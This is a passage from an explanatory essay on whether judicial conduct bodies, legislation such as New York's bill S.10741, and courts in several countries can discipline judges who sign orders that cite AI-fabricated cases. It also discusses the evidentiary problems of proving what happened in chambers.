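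People may also be less likely to check a citation once it appears in an order a judge has signed. Bonar told the appeal court that she had assumed the authorities in the official record "had already been vetted". Mixon uses the term "citation laundering" for the way an invented case gains credibility each time it passes into a more official document. Bonar is not a reliable witness about her own research, but more careful lawyers could make the same assumption. If nobody appeals the order, it can mislead people who had no part in the original case.

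The parties bear most of the harm. Shahid waited 20 months from her request to reopen the divorce, and won only another hearing. After almost eight months, Payne's case was back at the stage it had reached before Scott signed the order. Fleischman complained that the remedy for the state's mistake was for his client to spend "months or years more in prison waiting for a resolution". She may not get a new trial even then, because the Georgia Supreme Court did not decide that question. Bonar's $5,000 went to the court, and Torres had to pay his own costs.

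An appeal also corrects only the order before the court. The Georgia justices did not require anyone to examine Leslie's drafts in other cases, or other proposed orders that Scott had signed. Suppose losing parties appeal one in ten orders with invented cases, and somebody notices the problem in half of those appeals. Appeal courts would then examine the invented cases in only one of every 20 such orders, and the other 19 would stand.

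Even then, the consequences for the judge are slight. Scott has to issue a new order, and the judge in Henry County received one sentence of criticism. The Fifth Circuit went further and took the Mississippi case away from Wingate, but judges who sign lawyers' drafts will usually risk only being told to redo the work.

Published appeal decisions can also warn other judges. Shahid was a prominent warning in Georgia, and at least one Fulton County judge responded within two weeks. But about ten weeks after Shahid, Scott signed the order in Payne, which contained invented cases from the winning side's lawyer. The following June, in Henry County Schools, the Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that it had to remind lawyers and lower courts of their responsibilities "yet again".

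## Whether judicial conduct bodies can enforce the duty

An appeal seldom has any consequence for the judge beyond having to write a new order, so any penalty for failing to check AI output would normally have to come from a conduct body. That body would first have to establish that its own rules against punishing ordinary legal errors don't apply.

### Why conduct bodies leave legal errors alone

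Anyone can file a complaint against an American federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The complaint goes first to the chief judge of the circuit, the region a federal appeals court covers. The chief judge may dismiss it if it is "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling", a restriction lawyers call the merits exclusion.

The exclusion covers the ruling but not everything the judge did while making it. In the Judicial Council for the Fifth Circuit's *Complaint Number 05-19-90076*, a government body complained about a trial judge who had thrown out a criminal case over a prosecutor's alleged failures to share evidence. At a hearing, the judge had also made disparaging remarks about female lawyers. The appeals court had already reversed the dismissal and criticised the remarks in a footnote. Only an appeal could correct the dismissal, but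 a conduct body could consider the remarks without deciding whether the judge had got the law right.

Most American states base their rules for judges on the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct. Rule 2.2 requires judges to uphold and apply the law, but under a comment on the rule, the "good-faith errors of fact or law" that judges sometimes make don't violate it. In England and Wales, the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office doesn't consider complaints about judges' decisions or how they manage a case.

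Proving misconduct is another obstacle. In the Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Disposition of Complaint 25-178* (2026), a litigant accused a judge of improper rulings, bias and incompetence. He cited one-word rulings on important questions and the judge's alleged admission that she wasn't competent to handle complex commercial cases. He also included an AI-generated report that he called impartial. The commission answered that it had no power to overturn legal rulings and could discipline a judge only on "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct, which it hadn't found. That standard is higher than the one in most civil cases, where a claim must only be more likely true than not, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

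An order that cites an invented case is clear and convincing evidence that the citation is false, but much weaker evidence of what the judge did before signing.

### Routes from error to misconduct

According to the commentary on the federal rules for judicial conduct complaints, the merits exclusion doesn't bar an allegation that a judge conspired with a prosecutor to reach a ruling, because the allegation attacks the conspiracy and not the correctness of the ruling. A complaint that a judge signed an AI draft without reading it could also avoid the exclusion, since signing an unread draft is improper even if the draft is right. But a complainant who has only the published order usually can't know whether the judge read the draft. A complaint that the order cites a nonexistent case is easier to prove, though it also sounds more like a complaint about the ruling.

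Conduct bodies already handle a similar problem when judges are slow to rule. Under the federal rules, delay in a single ruling isn't normally misconduct, but "habitual delay in a significant number of unrelated cases" can be. The English conduct office has publicly disciplined judges for long delays in delivering judgments. A conduct body can find this kind of neglect without deciding who should have won the cases. It could treat failure to check citations the same way, counting a single lapse as an error and repeated lapses as neglect.

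Some state courts also allow discipline for the legal error itself if it is serious enough. In *In re Quirk* (1997), which concerned a judge who had sentenced offenders to attend church, the Louisiana Supreme Court held that a judge can be disciplined for a legal error only if the ruling was contrary to clear law and the error was egregious, made in bad faith or part of a pattern. An invented citation easily meets the first requirement, because no reasonable lawyer could argue that a nonexistent case is good law. It is harder to say whether a single invented citation is egregious, especially if genuine cases support the same point.

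Rule 2.5 of the Model Code offers a more direct route, because it requires judges to perform their duties competently and diligently. Its first comment defines competence to include the "thoroughness, and preparation reasonably necessary" for the job. Hoeflich wrote in September 2025 that a judge who relied on a hallucinated case would have to explain how it happened, and "may well face discipline" if the explanation was that nobody had checked the citations. He applied this to cases that lawyers had submitted as well as to the judge's own research. The word "reasonably" weakens the rule, because a conduct body would have to decide how much checking a busy judge must do for each order, and court guidance seldom specifies an amount.

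If someone else in chambers used the AI, Rule 2.12 may fit better, because it requires judges to make the staff they direct act consistently with the judge's own obligations. Neals had told his staff not to use AI for research or drafting, which would count in his favour, but a conduct body could still ask what he had done to find out whether they obeyed. The rule doesn't make a judge responsible for every mistake a clerk makes, so it is narrower than the English personal responsibility clause, under which the judge is responsible for the clerk's draft however good the supervision was.

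Rule 1.2 requires judges to promote public confidence in the judiciary. An order with invented parties damages that confidence, but so does a judge's disclosure that an earlier order contained them. Under this rule alone, a judge who hid the mistake might look better than one who disclosed it. The rule therefore works best in support of another charge.

Judges can also commit misconduct after the error. Rule 2.16 requires them to be candid and honest with disciplinary agencies, so lying to investigators about a citation would be misconduct even if the original error was innocent. It is less clear what judges must tell the parties. Wingate issued a ruling in which he called the errors in his restraining order "clerical" and refused to restore the original to the docket. A complaint about that refusal would concern the merits of the ruling, while his honesty would be at issue if the complaint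 alleged that "clerical" was misleading.

### Technology competence in three states

Arizona amended its code of judicial conduct on 25 September 2025, effective 1 September 2026. Under a new comment on Rule 2.5, a competent judge must be able to use the technology that the work involves and must know its advantages and dangers. Hoeflich notes that the state modelled the language on a comment in the professional rules for lawyers, and he doubts judges needed a specific rule.

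He has a point, because a judge who doesn't check citations already falls short of the thoroughness that the old comment required. Under the Model Code, comments explain the rules but don't add binding duties. The new wording is more useful against a judge who claims not to have known that chatbots invent cases. Under the old comment, a conduct body might have accepted this as an innocent mistake made in good faith. In Arizona, not knowing about a well-known risk is now itself evidence of incompetence.

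The comment doesn't mention AI, which should help it last, but it also doesn't specify which risks judges must know about. Most judges have presumably heard that AI can invent cases, but fewer may know that a legal database's AI tool can misdescribe a real one. The comment had been in force for only three months by the start of December 2026, so the state's commission has had little time to apply it.

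Ethics authorities in two other states had reached a similar position two years earlier without changing their codes. Hoeflich cites a West Virginia opinion of 13 October 2023 and a Michigan opinion of 27 October 2023, both of which treat technical competence as part of a judge's general competence. The West Virginia opinion also limits delegation, allowing judges to use AI for research but never to reach a conclusion on the outcome of a case. Judges request such opinions to find out in advance whether something is ethical, and the opinions usually guide conduct bodies without binding them. A West Virginia judge who used AI to decide a case would find it hard to claim not to have been warned, but a conduct body would still have to discover what the judge had done.

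### New York's bill on fabricated authority

On 16 November 2026, New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced bill S.10741 to distinguish error from misconduct in statute. Under the bill, a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly including, relying on or adopting fabricated legal authority in a judicial writing. The bill would not ban AI, so the headline of the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is misleading, though the article itself explains that using AI would not by itself be misconduct.

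The New York bill's definition of fabricated authority covers invented cases and quotations, and real sources that the judge describes in a materially false way, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). "Material" means capable of affecting the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. An invented case that could have affected the analysis could therefore be material even if genuine authorities would have led to the same result. The bill excludes good-faith interpretations of unsettled law, immaterial typing and clerical errors, and other immaterial errors that the judge can correct quickly without adverse consequences.

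The word "adopting" covers proposed orders. A judge who signed a lawyer's draft containing invented cases would have adopted them, even if no one in chambers had used a chatbot. This wording avoids the dispute in California about whether a standard for judges "using generative AI" applies to text that lawyers wrote.

The bill is also narrower because it covers only legal authority. If it had applied to Wingate's restraining order, it would have covered the invented phrases attributed to House Bill 1193 and the nonexistent *Cousins* case, but not the eleven plaintiffs who weren't parties or the declarations from people who may not exist. In the opinion Neals issued, it would have covered the false quotations from court decisions, but not the false statements attributed to the defendants. An invented fact can hurt a litigant just as badly as an invented case, and New York's commission would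 have to deal with invented facts under the existing rules.

"Knowingly" is simple, but few judges will cite a case they know to be fake, so most cases would depend on whether the judge acted "recklessly". Under New York's criminal law, a person acts recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. If the commission took a similar approach, carelessness would not be enough, and it would have to show that the judge knew the draft might contain false authorities and signed it anyway.

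Under the bill, the commission would have to consider how many authorities were fabricated, how material they were, whether they affected the result, which verification procedures applied, what training the judge had received and whether the error was repeated. On training, the courts' interim policy requires judges to complete a course before using AI at work, and a judge who has taken it would find it hard to deny knowing about hallucination.

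New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct can impose penalties from admonishment to removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top NY Judge's 'Stupid' Sentencing Remark Draws Ethics Complaint*. Under the bill, it could also send a finding of misconduct to the State Assembly, which would consider impeachment. The commission arguably has enough power already, because the state constitution allows it to discipline judges for "persistent failure" to perform their duties and for conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice. With the bill, judges would mainly gain advance notice that recklessly signing a decision that cites fabricated authority counts as misconduct.

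The bill has not become law. It was in the Senate Rules Committee in mid-November, and the commission told the Queens Daily Eagle that it was reviewing the text and had no immediate comment. Hinchey says the bill would be the first law of its kind in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session. But the two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so unless the bill passes by then, she will have to reintroduce it, and the wording may change.

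### Complaints and sanctions so far

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of an American conduct body sanctioning a judge over an AI-generated error. Hoeflich wrote in 2025 that judges might well face discipline, but in *Ethical Issues with Judicial Use of Generative AI* (2026) he saw no sign that sanctions were coming "anytime soon". He thought judges were instead dealing with the problem through published advice and embarrassment, since a faulty order is usually withdrawn or reversed once somebody finds the hallucination.

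No published order disciplines Wingate or Neals, or dismisses a complaint naming either of them, over the faulty rulings. Someone may still have complained. The federal Act keeps investigations confidential, and dismissal orders usually omit the judge's name, as the Fifth Circuit memorandum about the disparaging remarks did. When Bloomberg Government asked New York's commission about a complaint on another subject, its counsel likewise replied that he was "precluded by law from commenting".

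A federal complaint about either judge might also have ended without a sanction. A chief judge can close a complaint if the judge it concerns has taken "appropriate corrective action", and both men withdrew their rulings and tightened their procedures. If a complaint succeeds, the circuit's judicial council can censure the judge or stop assigning new cases to the judge for a time, but only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure.

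In November 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry into a federal judge in the state of Acre whose ruling cited nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT. The judge called this a simple mistake, attributed it to a member of staff and pointed to the workload. Press reports at the time reported the opening of the inquiry but no penalty. The council writes the rules on AI and has disciplinary power over judges, so it can enforce its own responsibility clause. In England, by contrast, the judiciary's guidance and the conduct office's rules are separate documents that don't refer to the same duty. Spain's judicial council has also opened proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT.

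The strongest language has come from India's Supreme Court. In February 2026, it considered a trial court order from Andhra Pradesh that relied on fake judgments (four, according to Law and Other Things). LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* quotes the justices as saying that such a decision "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. The state's High Court had taken a milder view. LiveLaw reports that the High Court noted that AI had generated the judgments, but decided the dispute on its merits and dismissed the challenge with a word of caution.

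In their remark, the Supreme Court justices appear to draw the line by looking only at the ruling, without mentioning what the judge knew or how carefully anyone checked. But they made the remark when they opened their inquiry, before hearing full argument, and said they would examine the consequences. They asked for submissions from the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, and later urged the Bar Council to set up an expert panel. The Bar Council regulates lawyers, while India's constitution gives each state's High Court disciplinary control over the state's trial judges. In this case, the power to punish the judge therefore belongs to the court that had responded with a caution.

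A similar mismatch appears in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The justices called it "yet again a case" in which a tribunal had relied on hallucinated material as precedent, and they set aside both the tribunal's judgment and the appeal judgment that had upheld it. According to RawLaw, the bank swore that its lawyers had never cited the fake authorities and that these came from the tribunal's own research. The court nevertheless directed the Bar Council to write guidelines on AI for lawyers. If the bank was right, such guidelines would not have prevented the error. No penalty has been reported for the trial judge or the tribunal's members.

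### Three judges who signed a false citation

These tests produce different results depending on how the false citation got through. Suppose a judge has worked with the same clerk for eight years and never found an invented case in the clerk's drafts. The judge has banned AI use in a written policy, reads the evidence, decides the case and looks up three of the draft's 20 citations at random. The clerk, short of time, has taken one invented case from a chatbot. The judge's check had a 15% chance of finding it.

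Disciplining this judge seems wrong. The judge supervised the clerk, as Rule 2.12 requires, and had good reason to trust the draft. A conduct body might think looking up three citations wasn't enough. But the judge honestly believed the rest were genuine, and that belief wasn't foolish, so the New York bill wouldn't apply either. Only the Indian remark, taken literally, would make this misconduct. Under a personal responsibility clause, the judge still has to answer for the order, which in practice means correcting it and apologising.

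A judge who signs 400 orders a year without opening any of the cases they cite has failed in diligence in all 400, including the ones without a mistake. A conduct body will probably hear about it only when somebody finds an invented case, and the judge can then describe that order as a single lapse. Under the New York bill, the judge would be reckless if the court's training had explained the risk. But the bill requires a fabricated authority, so it wouldn't apply if luck or a good clerk had kept them out of the orders.

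A judge is easiest to discipline after receiving a specific warning. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, the mother's lawyer told the trial court that the father's brief cited a case that didn't exist, and the judge's ruling relied on it anyway. A conduct body could prove that kind of warning from the court file, without a confession or a search history. But a warning in a brief doesn't prove that the judge read it, and a judge who looked up the case name might have found the real *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* and decided that the lawyer was mistaken. That would have been poor research but arguably in good faith.

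Wingate's corrected order is a harder case, because the warning from the state's lawyers didn't lead anyone to *Cousins*. Whether missing it was reckless or careless probably depends on what chambers did in the day between the warning and the correction.

Discipline works best when an opposing lawyer has already checked the AI output. A judge who never checks it probably lets more errors through but leaves much less evidence.

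### Judicial independence

Conduct bodies avoid policing legal errors mainly to protect judicial independence, but that reason is weaker when a judge cites an invented case. Whether a case exists doesn't depend on anyone's legal philosophy, and a rule against citing nonexistent cases favours neither side in a dispute. A judge can follow the rule and still reach whatever result they think is right.

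Misdescribed cases are more troublesome because lawyers often disagree about what a decision stands for, and the losing side often thinks the judge has described one falsely. If a conduct body had to rule on every such complaint, it would become a second court of appeal, staffed partly by people who aren't judges. New York's exclusion for good-faith interpretation of unsettled law would protect most honest disagreements, but the commission would first have to decide the legal question of whether the law was unsettled. It would be safer to begin with nonexistent sources and false quotations, and to discipline judges for misdescribing a real source only when no competent reader could have understood it that way.

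People could also use small citation errors to attack judges whose rulings they dislike. Some complainants are powerful litigants. In July 2025, the US Justice Department complained about James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, over comments suggesting that he feared the Trump administration might disobey court orders. Jeffrey Sutton, chief judge of the Sixth Circuit, dismissed the complaint that December, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. A separate complaint, described in the Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit's *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* (2025), objected to both Boasberg's comments and his actions in a case involving the department. Either complaint might have been harder to dismiss if it could have cited one false quotation in an old order, even though the quotation would have been unrelated to the real grievance.

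Grassley's inquiry doesn't fit that pattern neatly, since a Republican president appointed Wingate and a Democratic one appointed Neals. Still, a senator chose which judges to write to, and only after outsiders had found the errors. A conduct body that applied one published test to every complaint would be less open to suspicion than legislators who investigate judges one at a time. This supports letting New York's commission enforce the duty, but it also counts against the part of Hinchey's bill that sends findings to the Assembly. The majority party controls the Assembly, whereas the governor, the chief judge and the legislative leaders of both parties appoint the commission's members.

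### Whether judges would hide their mistakes

Discipline could make judges less willing to admit errors. A clerk who notices an invented case in an order already issued will find it harder to tell the judge if the discovery could end the judge's career. The judge may be tempted to correct the order without explaining why, or to leave it alone and hope nobody notices. The parties would be worse off than under a system that relied on embarrassment instead of discipline.

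Aviation regulators faced the same problem. American pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a confidential safety programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, because the regulator would rather learn about the mistake than punish it. A conduct body could adopt a similar rule for judges who find a fabricated authority themselves, correct it promptly and tell the parties what happened. The protection shouldn't extend to a judge who knew the authority was false or who made the same mistake repeatedly.

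The federal provision on corrective action and the New York factor on whether the judge repeated the error could already work this way. But judges can't rely on either, because each leaves the result to whoever handles the complaint. A firm promise would do more to encourage a nervous judge to come forward.

Wingate and Neals both withdrew their rulings within about a day of hearing from lawyers, but neither found the errors himself. Wingate then waited about three months to explain the errors in his, until Grassley wrote to him. If a quick withdrawal were enough to avoid discipline, judges would have little reason to check before signing. Limiting protection from discipline to errors that chambers discovered without outside help would give judges a reason to go back over old orders.

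### Proving what happened in chambers

Unlike an appeal court, a conduct body can investigate chambers by asking the judge for a written response, interviewing the clerks and sometimes demanding documents. The *Morgan* cases stop losing parties from questioning a judge about how the judge reached a decision, but a conduct body isn't a party trying to win the case.

A judicial conduct body may still be unable to get the evidence it needs. In 2012, investigators for the Massachusetts Commission on Judicial Conduct sought a Boston judge's notes and testimony about how he had decided cases, after a prosecutor accused him of bias. The state's highest court refused to make him provide them, recognising an absolute privilege for a judge's thought processes that extends to confidential discussions with staff about a decision. The court did not rule out questions about improper outside influences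 on the judge.

How the privilege would apply to a chatbot is unsettled. A judge could argue that it covers prompts because they are like a private conversation with a clerk. An investigator could reply that a commercial program that suggests the winner is an outside influence. Investigators should find it easier to ask whether anyone opened a cited case, because that question concerns a fact and not the judge's reasoning. The privilege would therefore protect a judge who delegated the decision to a chatbot more than one who only failed to verify its output.

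Without records, the number of false citations may be the best evidence. Suppose that nine judges in ten check their drafts and catch 90% of false citations, while the tenth never checks. If each judge receives a draft with one false citation, it survives in 9% of all cases because a careful judge missed it and in 10% because nobody looked. A published order with one false citation is then only slightly more likely to come from the judge who never checks:

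0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 0.53

That is far below the clear and convincing standard. But if each draft contains three false citations and a careful judge's misses are independent, all three will get past that judge only one time in a thousand. The chance that an order with three false citations comes from the judge who never checks then rises to about 99%. Misses tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the calculation supports the New York bill's instruction to consider how many authorities were fabricated.

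A log would help the investigator and protect careful judges. The judge with the trusted clerk could use it to show that chambers had banned AI and that somebody had looked up three of the citations, instead of asking the conduct body to take this on trust.

Even good evidence is useful only if someone complains. If outsiders notice one faulty order in ten, complain about half of those and succeed with one complaint in five, then judges face discipline for one faulty order in a hundred. Judges depend on their reputations and in many states have to win elections, so even a remote chance of public censure may worry them. But it is a weak reason to spend an afternoon looking up 20 cases.

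Appeal judges could improve those odds. Under Rule 2.15 of the Model Code, a judge who knows that another judge has broken the code in a way that raises a substantial question about fitness must inform the appropriate authority. If conduct bodies made clear that recklessly signing a decision that cites fabricated authority is misconduct, appeal judges who found such a decision would sometimes have to report the judge as well as the lawyer. Complaints would then no longer depend on a losing party who wants to prolong the dispute, though they would still arise only in cases that somebody had appealed.
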